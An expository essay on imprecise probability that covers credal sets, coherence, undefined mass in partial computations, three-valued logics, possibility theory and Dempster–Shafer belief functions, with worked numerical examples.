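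Peter Walley, a statistician who wrote the standard account of imprecise probability in 1991, preferred to define independence in terms of learning. One quantity is *epistemically irrelevant* to another if learning its value would leave the lower expectations of all payoffs on the other unchanged. The first can be irrelevant to the second without the second being irrelevant to the first, so he called two quantities independent only if the irrelevance holds both ways. An analyst who says "these failures are independent" therefore has to decide whether the claim is about each possible measure or about what we would learn about one failure from the other. If it is about each measure, the set that accurately represents the claim may not be convex.

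### Buying and selling prices

Walley read L(f) as the highest price a person would pay for f, and U(f) as the lowest price at which they would sell it. The statistician Cedric Smith had made this reading possible in 1961 by questioning de Finetti's assumption that someone who won't buy at a price must be willing to sell at it.

Walley placed two conditions on these prices. The first, *avoiding sure loss*, is that they must not allow a Dutch book.

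The stronger condition, *coherence*, requires each price to be as good as the person's other prices imply. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* illustrates this with a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. Suppose the contestant will pay €5,000 for the first prize but won't sell the second for less than €6,000.

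| Trade | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first prize for €5,000 | +€5,000 | €0 | −€5,000 |
| Sell the second prize for €5,000 | +€5,000 | €0 | −€4,000 |

Selling the second prize for €5,000 is never worse than a trade the contestant already accepts, so the asking price of €6,000 is too high. These prices don't lead to a sure loss, but the contestant hasn't worked out all their consequences.

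If a person has a buying price for every payoff, coherence amounts to three rules:

- L(f) is at least the smallest amount that f can pay.
- L(cf) = cL(f) for any positive number c.
- L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g).

The last rule is an inequality because the worst measure for f may not be the worst for g. In the hundred cards, L(red) + L(blue) is 0.70, while L(red or blue) is 0.90. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out that avoiding sure loss doesn't guarantee even the first rule. Someone who offers at most £1 for a ticket certain to pay at least £5 risks no loss, but the offer is absurdly low.

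Prices and credal sets are two descriptions of the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* sets out the lower envelope theorem, by which buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of probability measures. Several sets can give the same prices, but only one of them is convex and includes its boundary.

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that buying prices are weak evidence of belief, because a person may refuse all but very favourable bets. Mark Kaplan answers that forcing someone to name a single number doesn't give them a reason for it. Williamson's objection is a good argument against using prices to measure belief, but a weaker one against using coherence to check whether a set of stated bounds fits together.

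### Building a set from judgements

Keynes thought that some pairs of probabilities can't be compared, while others can be ranked even though nobody can measure the difference between them. The statistician I. J. Good based a working method on comparisons. He described belief as a black box that yields judgements such as "X is more likely than Y", and held that a calculation using only inequalities as inputs should produce only inequalities.

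To build a credal set this way, we write each judgement we can defend as an inequality. We then find the smallest and largest expected values the inequalities allow. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, uses as an example a football match in which the home team wins, draws or loses with probabilities w, d and l.

| Judgement | Inequality |
|---|---|
| The home team is no more likely to win than not to win | w ≤ 1/2 |
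| A win is at least as likely as a draw | w ≥ d |
| A draw is at least as likely as a loss | d ≥ l |

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. On a graph, the measures that meet all these conditions fill a triangle. An expected value changes at a constant rate in any direction across the triangle, so its smallest and largest values occur at corners. If a win earns three league points and a draw earns one, the expected number of points is 3w + d.

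| Corner of the triangle (w, d, l) | Expected points |
|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2.00 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.75 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.33 |

The three judgements therefore imply between 1.33 and 2 expected points, and a probability of winning between 1/3 and 1/2. Larger problems can have too many corners to list, but linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a quantity under linear constraints, finds the bounds without listing them.

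Walley calls the result the *natural extension*. *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008) defines it as the smallest coherent lower expectation that is at least as high as every lower expectation the person has stated. It therefore includes every consequence of the person's judgements without adding anything they don't support.

The same calculation reveals contradictions. If someone adds that the home team has at least a 0.4 probability of losing, no measure fits, because the other judgements allow at most 1/3. A person willing to bet on all four judgements would be open to a sure loss. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) studies how to run this check efficiently.

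Known averages also give linear constraints. If a train's average delay is 2 minutes and it never leaves early, the probability of a delay of 20 minutes or more is at most 0.10, since anything higher would push the average above 2. Independence is harder to include because, when the probabilities of two events are both unknown, assuming they are independent means multiplying one unknown by another, which ordinary linear programming can't handle.

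### Constraints, contamination and experts

Statisticians often start instead from one base measure and allow for the possibility that it is wrong. A *contamination* set contains every measure of the form (1 − δ)p + δq, where p is the base measure, q can be any measure and δ is a small number. For any event A that is neither certain nor impossible, the lower probability is (1 − δ)p(A) and the upper probability is δ higher.

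A third method collects measures from several experts and takes all their weighted averages. Suppose the base measure for the match is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) with δ = 0.10, and three experts give (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.45, 0.30, 0.25).

| Source of the set | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walley's three judgements | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.33 | 1.33 to 2.00 |
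| Contamination of a base measure | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 1.62 to 1.92 |
| Three experts | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 1.55 to 1.80 |

The set built from judgements is the widest, but each of its edges comes from a judgement that a critic can dispute separately. Contamination suits cases where a well-tested model might occasionally fail. It works badly for rare events. If the base measure gives a disaster a probability of 0.001, a δ of 0.10 raises the upper probability to about 0.10, and nearly all of that comes from δ.

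The range of the experts' probabilities depends on which experts were available. If all three read the same newspaper, their agreement narrows the range without adding evidence. Disagreement widens it, even when there is plenty of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one who says a coin favours heads and one who says it favours tails. The width of a range is therefore a poor measure of how much somebody knows.

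Averaging the experts' probabilities would remove the range, but, as with the bent coins, two events that every expert considers independent can be dependent under the average. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish also proved in 1989 that when people differ in both their probabilities and their values, no compromise with a single probability measure and a single scale of values will respect every preference they share.

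### Indeterminate belief and imprecise measurement

A range of probabilities can mean two different things. A doctor who puts a patient's chance of recovery at "70 to 80 per cent" may have a more exact opinion, say 76 per cent, that careful questioning would bring out. Levi called such a belief *imprecise*, because the belief is exact and only its measurement is rough. He called a belief *indeterminate* when the person has considered the evidence clearly and concluded that it doesn't warrant an exact number. Someone given the description of the hundred cards has an indeterminate belief about red, so further questioning would not narrow their range of 0.40 to 0.60 to a single number.

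Confusingly, "imprecise probability" is now the general name for both. Levi read Good's black box as containing an exact probability that people can't see directly, although some of Good's remarks suggest he meant it only as an aid to calculation.

The distinction matters when a defender of a single best guess asks which number in the range is correct. It is reasonable to ask the doctor to try harder, since one measure in the set correctly describes the doctor's opinion. With the cards, introspecting more carefully doesn't help, and the way to narrow the range is to look at the 20 cards.

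### Bounds too wide to use

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 0.95 probability of success, and succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent, the plan's probability of success is about 0.36. If the relationship between the steps is unknown, that probability can be anything from 0 to 0.95. It reaches 0.95 when the steps all fail together or not at all. When no two steps ever fail together, it is 0, because the 20 failure probabilities of 0.05 add up to 1 and so one step always fails.

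A range of 0 to 0.95 looks useless, and critics of credal sets expect such wide ranges often. Defenders reply that the width comes from the problem. The figure of 0.36 assumes independence, which nobody in this example has checked, and the range shows what to investigate next. Adding one further judgement, that success in the earlier steps never makes the next step less likely to succeed, raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.36.

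This reply works only if someone can defend the extra judgement. When nobody can, the wide range is an accurate report but gives little guidance, unless the probability at which the decision would change lies outside it. Walley accepted that a range of 0 to 1, which evidence may never narrow, has little practical use.

### Arbitrary edges

The complaint about false precision in a single probability seems to apply to both ends of a range too, since it can be hard to say why a lower probability should be 0.40 and not 0.4001. For the hundred cards, the endpoint comes from counting, but nobody can say why δ should be 10% and not 11%. Williamson argues that if doubt about a number calls for a set of numbers, doubt about the set seems to call for a set of sets, and so on. He thinks the right place to stop is a single probability.

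The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that every model has to stop somewhere, and that we should add only as much detail as the problem needs. Bounds can reflect how well tested a coin is, even for a single toss, which is a reason to include at least that much detail. This practical reply would not satisfy someone who wanted an exact description of a person's state of mind.

Other writers make the boundary of the set gradual. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin grade probability measures by their reliability and use only those above a threshold, but the threshold is then an arbitrary boundary. Lyon (2017) treats belief as vague and adds a best guess to the set, and reports evidence that this can make estimates combined from several people more accurate.

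In practice, the most useful defence is that a bound can be moved in a safe direction. Someone who thinks a lower probability is about 0.40 can report 0.35 and lose only some information, whereas moving a single best guess up or down doesn't make it safer. We can also vary the edges of the set to see whether they affect the decision. In the contamination example, the lower expectation is 1.71 points if δ is 5% and 1.53 if it is 15%. If a decision requires only that the team expects more than 1.5 points, any δ in that range gives the same answer.

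### Intervals that discard dependence

The separate ranges for red and blue do not show that the two probabilities always add up to 0.90. Walley shows that losing this kind of information can change the value of a bet. From three judgements about a match, he derives probability ranges for a win, a draw and a loss by the home team, then keeps only those ranges. They allow the measure (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which contradicts one of the judgements by making a draw more likely than a win. A bet that wins £1 if the home team wins and loses £1 if it draws has a lower expectation of zero under the original set, but about −17p under the ranges alone.

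As another example, suppose two coin tosses each have a 1/2 chance of heads, but the second may depend on the first in any way. The probability of at least one head is between 1/2 and 1, and the probability of two heads is between 0 and 1/2. The expected number of heads is the sum of these two probabilities, and it is exactly 1 however the tosses are related. But adding the lower bounds gives 1/2, and adding the upper bounds gives 3/2. Belief functions, a narrower kind of lower probability, can't represent this example.

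Walley solves this by working with lower expectations of payoffs instead of lower probabilities of events. "A win is at least as likely as a draw" then becomes L(f) ≥ 0, where L(f) is the lower expectation of a payoff f that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a draw. The lower expectations of all payoffs completely determine a convex set of probabilities that includes its boundary. But the results are harder to report, because two numbers for each event are no longer enough. A practical compromise is to publish the constraints along with the ranges, so that readers can calculate bounds for new questions from the original judgements.

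## Representing the absence of an answer

When judgements contradict one another, as some of those about the football match did, no probability measure fits them all, so a win has no smallest or largest probability. Giving a range of 0 to 1 would wrongly imply that every probability is still possible.

### Where answers go missing

A total function gives a value for every input, but the partial function 1/x has no value at 0. More research won't find one, because a number y equal to 1/0 would have to satisfy 0 × y = 1, and 0 × y is always 0.

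Programs compute partial functions too. For example, a program might take a whole number, subtract 2 until it reaches 0, and then print "done". If it starts from 6, it stops after three subtractions. If it starts from 7, it passes through 5, 3, 1 and −1 and never stops. Someone who checks on it after an hour sees only that it is still running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

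Computer scientists often call this kind of missing answer "nontermination". Dalrymple avoids using the word for partiality in general because partiality can also come from inconsistency, as in the football judgements.

A question can also rest on a false assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* gives the example of "Mary has stopped smoking". Both this sentence and "Mary hasn't stopped smoking" imply that Mary used to smoke. In classical logic, a claim implied by both a sentence and its negation must be true in every possible situation, but Mary might never have smoked. One explanation, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson, is that both sentences presuppose that Mary smoked, and that neither is true or false if she didn't. Some definitions of an AI catastrophe, such as the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", may have similar presuppositions.

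### Writing down a missing answer

The simplest construction adds a value, written ⊥ and read "undefined", to the set X of ordinary answers. A partial function then becomes a total one that returns ⊥ wherever it had no value. If one step of a calculation returns ⊥, every later step that needs its result also returns ⊥. Dalrymple gives matching constructions for open alternatives and for chance.

| | There is always an answer | There may be no answer |
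|---|---|---|
| A single result | a member of X | a member of X, or ⊥ |
| Open alternatives | a nonempty set of answers | a set of answers that may be empty |
| Chance | a probability measure | a subprobability |

The set of possible colours is {red, blue} for one of the 20 uncounted cards and empty for a colourless card. But if a card could be either red or colourless, combining {red} with the empty set gives just {red}, which loses the possibility that the card is colourless. We need to keep ⊥ in the set and write {red, ⊥}.

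The undefined mass of a subprobability s is u = 1 − Σ s(x), which is 0.10 for the hundred cards. If "not red" means that the card has some other colour, the conjugacy rule must subtract u, so the upper probability of red is 1 − u − L(blue) = 0.60. Omitting u would give 0.70.

With the cards, we find u by counting. With a program, we may have to calculate it. Suppose a counter starts at 1. At each step it goes down by 1 with probability 1/3 or up by 1 with probability 2/3, and the program stops if the counter reaches 0. Let q be the probability that it ever stops. The counter either goes straight to 0, or goes up to 2 and then has to come down a level twice, with probability q each time. So

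q = 1/3 + (2/3)q².

This equation has two solutions, 1/2 and 1. The probability of having stopped is 0.33 after one step, 0.41 after three and 0.44 after five, and keeps rising towards 1/2 without passing it. So q and the undefined mass are both 1/2. If the counter were equally likely to go up or down, q would be 1 and there would be no undefined mass, even though an endless run would still be possible.

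### Truth with gaps

Stephen Kleene published a three-valued logic in 1938 for reasoning about partial functions. In his strong truth tables, T means true, F means false and U means undefined.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | T | T |
| T | U | F | U | T |
| T | F | F | F | T |
| U | T | U | U | T |
| U | U | U | U | U |
| U | F | U | F | U |
| F | T | T | F | T |
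| F | U | T | F | U |
| F | F | T | F | F |

One way to understand the tables is to imagine two programs running side by side, one checking A and the other B. As soon as either finds its sentence true, we know that "A or B" is true, even if the other never stops. But if the program checking A never stops, a program that checks "not A" by running that program and reversing its result never stops either. So when A is undefined, "A or not A" is undefined too.

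The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no sentence built only from simple sentences with "and", "or" and "not" is true under every assignment of values in this logic, because such a sentence is undefined when all its simple sentences are. Arguments can still be valid. For example, if "A or B" is true and A is false, B must be true. Kleene also defined weak tables, in which one undefined part makes the whole sentence undefined. These suit a program that must finish checking every part before it can answer.

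Supervaluation treats gaps differently, by considering every way to fill them. Van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, considers "Pegasus has a white hind leg". Pegasus doesn't exist, and van Fraassen finds no plausible reason to call the sentence true or false. Each completion fills every gap with "true" or "false", and the ordinary two-valued rules then determine the values of longer sentences. A sentence is true if every completion makes it true, false if every completion makes it false, and otherwise neither.

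The two methods give different results for a colourless card, for which "it is red" has no truth value.

| Sentence | Strong Kleene | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|
| It is red | undefined | undefined |
| It is red or it is not red | undefined | true |
| It is red and it is not red | undefined | false |
| It is red or the pack has 100 cards | true | true |

Supervaluation keeps all the logical truths of ordinary two-valued logic. Van Fraassen argues that truth-value gaps are no reason to abandon them. For example, the argument "Mortimer is a man; if Mortimer is a man, he is mortal; so he is mortal" seems valid whether or not Mortimer exists, since the conclusion would be true if the premises were.

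However, supervaluation treats a gap as if it were an open alternative. This is right for the 20 uncounted cards, because each completion is a way the pack might really be. For the colourless cards, the completions are only a device for preserving logic. If we calculate the probability of red from completions in which each colourless card is either red or not, we get 0.40 to 0.70, the same mistaken range we got by reading "no colour" as "colour unknown".

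Contradictory information can give a sentence two truth values instead of none. Nuel Belnap imagined a computer that receives statements from several people, some of whom contradict each other. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so the computer would have to accept every unrelated claim. Belnap's logic avoids this by adding a fourth value, "both true and false".

*Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) studies probabilities for such claims, under which a contradiction can have a positive probability and "A or not A" can have a probability below 1. Suppose that in the records for 100 cards, 40 are marked "red", 30 "not red", 10 both and 20 neither. The records support "red" for 50 cards and "not red" for 40, so the two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, which add up to 0.90. This total alone doesn't show how many records are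 blank, because the 10 contradictory records are counted twice and offset 10 of the 20 blank ones.

### Called-off bets and undefined mass

De Finetti also used a third value for conditional statements in the 1930s. Baratgin explains in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* that de Finetti compared these statements to bets. "If the card has a colour, it is red" is true for a red card, false for a blue one and void for a colourless one. A bet on it is won, lost or called off in the same three cases.

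Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the card is red and nothing if it is blue. Its value depends on what happens if the card is colourless. Let k again be the number of red cards among the 20.

If a colourless card loses the stake, the ticket is worth (40 + k)/100 pounds, or between 40p and 60p. If a colourless card instead refunds the price x, as Gilio (2022) describes for bets on conditionals, the fair price satisfies

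x = (40 + k)/100 + 0.10x,

so x = (40 + k)/90, or between 44.4p and 66.7p. A cautious buyer would therefore pay up to 40p without the refund and up to 44.4p with it. The refund price is the conditional probability of red given that the card has a colour, multiplied by £1.

There are four reasonable ways to treat undefined mass.

| Treatment | Result for red | Use it when |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0.40 to 0.60, with 0.10 undefined | Others will use the result for purposes we can't foresee |
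| Condition it away | 0.444 to 0.667 | Only cases with an answer matter |
| Count it as the worst outcome | a £1 ticket is worth 40p to 60p | Having no answer is as bad as failing |
| Treat it as an open alternative | 0.40 to 0.70 | The answer may exist but nobody has checked |

Keeping the undefined mass is the safest default, because anyone who has the original figures can calculate the others later.

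Conditioning on getting an answer can make a system look better than it is. Suppose a navigation program finds a good route in 89 of 100 tests, finds a bad route in one, and never stops in the other ten. It is right in 89 of the 90 tests where it answers, or 98.9%. That figure is useful to a driver who also carries a map. A spacecraft that must land within a minute has no backup, so its engineers should count the ten unanswered tests as failures and use 89%.

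Conditioning is also harder when the undefined mass itself is uncertain. If nobody has checked the last ten cards, each may be red, blue or colourless. To find the largest probability of red given that the card has a colour, we have to condition each possible measure separately and then compare the results. The answer is 0.70, which occurs when all ten cards are red. Dividing the largest probability of red, 0.70, by the smallest probability that the card has a colour, 0.90, gives 0.78. This is too high because the first figure requires all ten cards to be red and the second requires them all to be colourless.

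For a simple ticket on red, counting a colourless card as a loss and treating it as an open alternative give the same lower value, 40p. The two treatments differ if having no answer is worse than getting the wrong one. If the ticket's owner must also pay a £1 penalty for a colourless card, its value falls to between 30p and 50p. Treating the ten cards as possibly red or blue would leave out the penalty.

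### Conditions with probability zero

If all the cards were colourless, conditioning on having a colour would mean dividing 0 by 0. The usual definition of conditional probability, p(A and B)/p(B), is undefined when p(B) is zero. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) argues that this is a serious problem for the definition, because some conditional probabilities seem obvious even when p(B) is zero.

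Suppose we pick a point at random from the surface of a perfectly round Earth. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere should be 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability of landing on it is zero, and the formula for conditional probability gives no answer because it divides by that zero. The formula also fails after a person learns that a die has landed on an odd number. "Even" then has probability zero, so the probability of "even" given "even" has no value, although it should be 1.

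Such cases are unavoidable in large spaces. Among mutually exclusive events, at most two can have a probability of at least 1/2, at most three can have at least 1/3, and so on. The events with positive probability can therefore be put in a list, though the list may be infinite. The points where an infinitely sharp dart might land are too numerous to list, so most of them must have probability zero under an ordinary measure.

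We could instead look at thin strips around the equator and shrink their width to zero. Strips of even width give 1/2, but strips that are always wider in the west than in the east can give more. Even natural choices can disagree. For example, we might want the probability that a point on a circle through both poles is within 45 degrees of the equator. Shrinking a strip of even width around the circle gives 0.50, while shrinking a wedge between two lines of longitude gives about 0.71, because the wedge is widest at the equator.

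Andrei Kolmogorov, who set out the standard rules of probability in 1933, dealt with this by defining conditional probability relative to an experiment, such as measuring the point's longitude. Hájek accepts that this elaborate definition gives the expected answers for the equator, but still prefers to take conditional probability as basic and derive ordinary probability from it. The polar circle is a reason for caution about how many of these values are obvious, because "given that the point is on this circle" doesn't determine a number until we know how we learned it.

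### Events outside the domain

A probability measure assigns values only to a chosen collection of events, called its domain, so some events may have no probability. Someone who knows only the four groups in the pack (40 red, 30 blue, 20 uncounted and 10 colourless) can give a probability to any combination of whole groups. "Red" has no probability here because it may include only some of the 20 uncounted ones.

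We can still put bounds on it. The inner measure of an event A is the probability of the largest event in the domain that fits inside A. The outer measure is the probability of the smallest event in the domain that contains A. The group of 40 certainly fits inside "red", and the groups of 40 and 20 together certainly contain it, so the inner measure is 0.40 and the outer measure is 0.60. When the domain is infinite, there may be no largest or smallest event. *On Some Equivalence Relations between Incidence Calculus and Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (2013) therefore defines the inner measure in general as

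μ₊(A) = sup{μ(X) : X ⊆ A, X in the domain},

where "sup" means the least number that none of these probabilities exceeds.

In this example, the gap in the domain comes from open alternatives, so a credal set describes it well. Other gaps are harder to fill. We can group the numbers between 0 and 1 into families, where two numbers share a family if their difference is rational, and form a set C by choosing one number from each family. If we shift C by each rational number between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 from any result that passes 1, we get an infinite list of non-overlapping copies of C that together cover the interval.

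A uniform measure can't give all these copies the same probability, for the same reason that it can't give every whole number the same probability. C therefore has no probability under this measure. Its inner measure is zero and its outer measure is positive, but assigning C a probability between them would break either uniformity or countable additivity.

Hájek also objects to treating every missing probability as a range. If Joe tosses a fair coin, the probability of heads is 1/2, but Hájek thinks there is no fact about the probability that Joe tosses it, because the example doesn't say who Joe is. A defender of credal sets can reply that "Joe tosses the coin" can be given the whole range from 0 to 1, and that every measure giving it a positive probability still gives heads a conditional probability of 1/2. Hájek answers that each of those measures assigns a number where the person has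 declined to assign any. This seems right when the example isn't about a particular Joe. If Joe is sitting across the table, whether he will toss the coin is an open question, and a range is reasonable.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

People sometimes omit an outcome because it hasn't occurred to them. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two ways of becoming aware of new possibilities. Someone guessing what film a cinema will show may have thought only of thrillers and comedies. They *expand* the set of outcomes if they realise the film could be a drama, and *refine* it if they realise the film's language could be easy or difficult, which splits each existing outcome in two.

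Conditionalization can't describe either change, because it only redistributes probability among outcomes that the person already has in mind. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are simple claims that exclude each other, and both had positive probability before, then

P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B),

where P is the old measure and P⁺ is the new one. Suppose the person gave thrillers 0.60 and comedies 0.40. If they now give dramas 0.20, thrillers fall to 0.48 and comedies to 0.32, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 2. If they then learn that the film isn't a drama, conditionalization takes them back to 0.60 and 0.40.

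The rule doesn't determine how much probability dramas should get. If that amount can be anything from 0 to 0.50, the new probability of a thriller ranges from 0.30 to 0.60.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratios should sometimes change. Suppose your partner says they have to work late, but you then see them enter your best friend's house. You are convinced that the two are having an affair until someone suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. The new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to their being just warm friends. Refinement can also change the ratios. If you realise that the film's language could be easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers, you may come to think a thriller more likely relative to a comedy.

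Defenders could say that in the surprise-party case you first learned that a party was possible, which didn't change the ratios, and then learned something about how likely it was. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step has no clear cause, since nothing happened after the suggestion, so separating the steps protects the rule but doesn't explain the change in belief. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore most plausible when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare.

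### Whether an "other" outcome is enough

Mathematically, we can replace a subprobability with an ordinary probability, without losing information, by adding an outcome called "none of the above". *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* notes that each subprobability on X matches exactly one probability measure on X with ⊥ added. The ordinary answers keep their weights, and ⊥ gets the undefined mass. For the pack, the extra outcome is "colourless", with probability 0.10.

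But ⊥ needs rules that ordinary outcomes don't. Later calculations have to pass it on, and anyone who works out an expected value has to decide what value to give it. While a program is still running, "no answer yet" also differs from "no answer ever", and calling both "other" hides the difference. In the counter example, the probability of having no answer yet falls from 0.67 after one step to 0.56 after five, while the probability of never getting one stays at 0.50. An observer can confirm that the program has stopped but may never be able to confirm that it will run forever.

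Unawareness is a harder case for the objection. Several philosophers use a "catch-all" for every theory that nobody has yet formulated. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can define it, since that seems to require them to grasp every possibility, including those they haven't thought of. They concede that this worry may rule out too much, because people have beliefs about many things they can't describe precisely. They still object that a model of belief shouldn't assume a catch-all, because rationality doesn't clearly require everyone to have one.

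A catch-all can still be useful when there is a record of past surprises. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base its probability on how often a person has encountered something unforeseen before. An insurer who met an unforeseen kind of claim in 3 of the last 50 years might put the probability of another next year at about 6%. Deciding how much money to set aside is harder, because the insurer doesn't know what the claim would be for. The same difficulty leads some writers to suspend judgement about how their actions will affect the far future.

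## Grading possibility and weighing evidence

A plain set of possible answers treats every answer alike, while a credal set can take a lot of judgement to build. Two other theories fall between them. Possibility theory grades how possible each answer is. Dempster–Shafer theory distributes a total weight of 1, as probability does, but can assign weight to a set of answers without dividing it among them.

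### Degrees of possibility

In the 1950s the economist G. L. S. Shackle suggested grading outcomes by how much they would surprise us. Lotfi Zadeh, who had invented fuzzy logic, introduced possibility theory in 1978, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it further. *The Probability of a Possibility* (2013) connects the two ideas by treating an outcome's degree of possibility as a measure of how little it would surprise us. An outcome with possibility 1 would not be surprising at all, and one with possibility 0 is impossible.

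At least one outcome must have possibility 1, because something has to happen. An event is exactly as possible as its most possible outcome, so for any events A and B

Poss(A or B) = max(Poss(A), Poss(B)).

The *necessity* of an event measures how far we can rule out the alternatives. *Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures* (2025) uses possibility and necessity to check the behaviour of computer systems, and defines necessity as Nec(A) = 1 − Poss(not A). It follows that Nec(A and B) is the smaller of Nec(A) and Nec(B).

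Suppose an engineer expects a repair to take one or two days, would be somewhat surprised by three and very surprised by four, and rules out anything longer. We might give one day and two days a possibility of 1 each, three days 0.6, and four days 0.2.

| Event | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Not one day | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| One or two days | 1 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
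| At most three days | 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Three or four days | 0.6 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

A claim is "fully possible" when nothing counts against it. "One day" and "not one day" can therefore both be fully possible without contradiction, as they are here, because two days would be just as unsurprising as one. For any event, at least one of the event and its negation must have possibility 1, so only a fully possible event can have a necessity above zero.

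Someone who knows nothing about the repair can give every length of time a possibility of 1. Every claim that could be true or false then has possibility 1 and necessity 0. Norton showed that no probability measure can express this neutrality. In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013), Dubois and Prade argue for distinguishing ignorance from randomness, partly because more evidence may remove ignorance.

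A drawback of the maximum rule is that small possibilities never add up. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, no winner would be more surprising than any other, so each ticket has possibility 1. "Ticket 1 wins" and "some other ticket wins" then get the same grade, although the second is 999 times as probable. Possibility theory therefore suits problems where we can rank outcomes by surprise but have no basis for counting them.

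### Mass on sets of outcomes

The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the basis for the second theory in 1967, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a theory of evidence in 1976. A *mass function* m gives each set of outcomes a number from 0 to 1, and these numbers add up to 1. The mass on a set is the weight of evidence that points to that set and to nothing more specific. Two measures of an event A follow from the masses:

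- The belief Bel(A) is the total mass on nonempty sets that lie wholly inside A.
- The plausibility Pl(A) is the total mass on sets that share at least one outcome with A.

If the empty set has no mass, Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). For the hundred cards, the masses are 0.40 on {red}, 0.30 on {blue}, 0.20 on {red, blue} and 0.10 on {colourless}.

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 |
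| Blue | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 |
| Red or blue | 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Colourless | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The mass on {red, blue} represents the open alternative. It counts fully towards the belief in "red or blue" but adds nothing to the belief in either colour alone. The mass function also preserves the exact total for red and blue, 0.90, which separate ranges for each colour would not.

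In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Zadeh (1986) treats such calculations as searches of a database. Here, 20 rows would have the entry "red or blue". Belief in red is the share of rows that certainly match a search for red, and plausibility is the share that might. Pichon points out in the 2025 lecture *Introduction to belief functions* that the theory extends both probability and reasoning with plain sets. If all the mass is on single outcomes, belief is an ordinary probability measure. If all the mass is on one set, we know only that the answer is in that set.

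Some versions of the theory, such as Philippe Smets's transferable belief model, also allow mass on the empty set. If we list only red and blue as outcomes, the mass of 0.10 for the colourless cards can go on the empty set, because neither outcome fits them. Dividing the other masses by 0.90 then gives red a belief of 0.444 and a plausibility of 0.667, the same figures we get by conditioning on the card having a colour.

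But mass on the empty set can also come from disagreement. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) interprets it as the amount of contradiction between two sources. Suppose a witness who is reliable nine times in ten says that the card is red. This contradicts the 0.30 of mass on blue, which adds 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 to the empty set and brings its total to 0.37. That total no longer shows how much comes from colourless cards and how much from disagreement, but listing "colourless" as an outcome keeps the two amounts separate.

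### Where the theories overlap with credal sets

Possibility measures are the plausibility functions of nested evidence, in which each set with mass contains the next smaller one. The engineer's grades correspond to masses of 0.4 on {1, 2}, 0.4 on {1, 2, 3} and 0.2 on {1, 2, 3, 4}. The plausibility of three days is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, as in the original grades. The card evidence is not nested, because neither {red} nor {blue} contains the other. The plausibility of "red or blue" is 0.90, whereas the maximum rule would give 0.60.

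Every belief function on a finite list of outcomes also corresponds to a credal set. To build the credal set, we divide the mass on each set of outcomes among its members in every possible way, and each division gives one probability measure. The smallest probability that any of these measures gives an event A is Bel(A), the total mass on sets wholly inside A, because all other mass can go to outcomes outside A.

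The reverse is not true, as the earlier example of two coin tosses with an unknown link shows. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) gives a simpler example. Exactly one of three events will happen, and none has a probability above 1/2. Each event has a lower probability of zero, so no single event can have any mass. But every pair has a lower probability of 1/2, because the third event has a probability of at most 1/2. Each of the three pairs would therefore need a mass of 1/2, for a total of 3/2 instead of the required 1.

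Pearl, a computer scientist who helped bring probability into AI, admits that people seldom know bounds this exact. He is more concerned about missing base rates. For example, a doctor may know that 90% of people with a disease have a certain symptom, and that 70% of people without the disease do too, but not know how common the disease is. Any one combination of disease and symptom could have a probability of zero, so no combination can have mass of its own.

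| Event | Lower probability |
|---|---|
| The patient has the symptom | 0.70 |
| The patient doesn't have the symptom | 0.10 |
| The patient has both the disease and the symptom, or neither | 0.30 |
| The patient has exactly one of the two | 0.10 |

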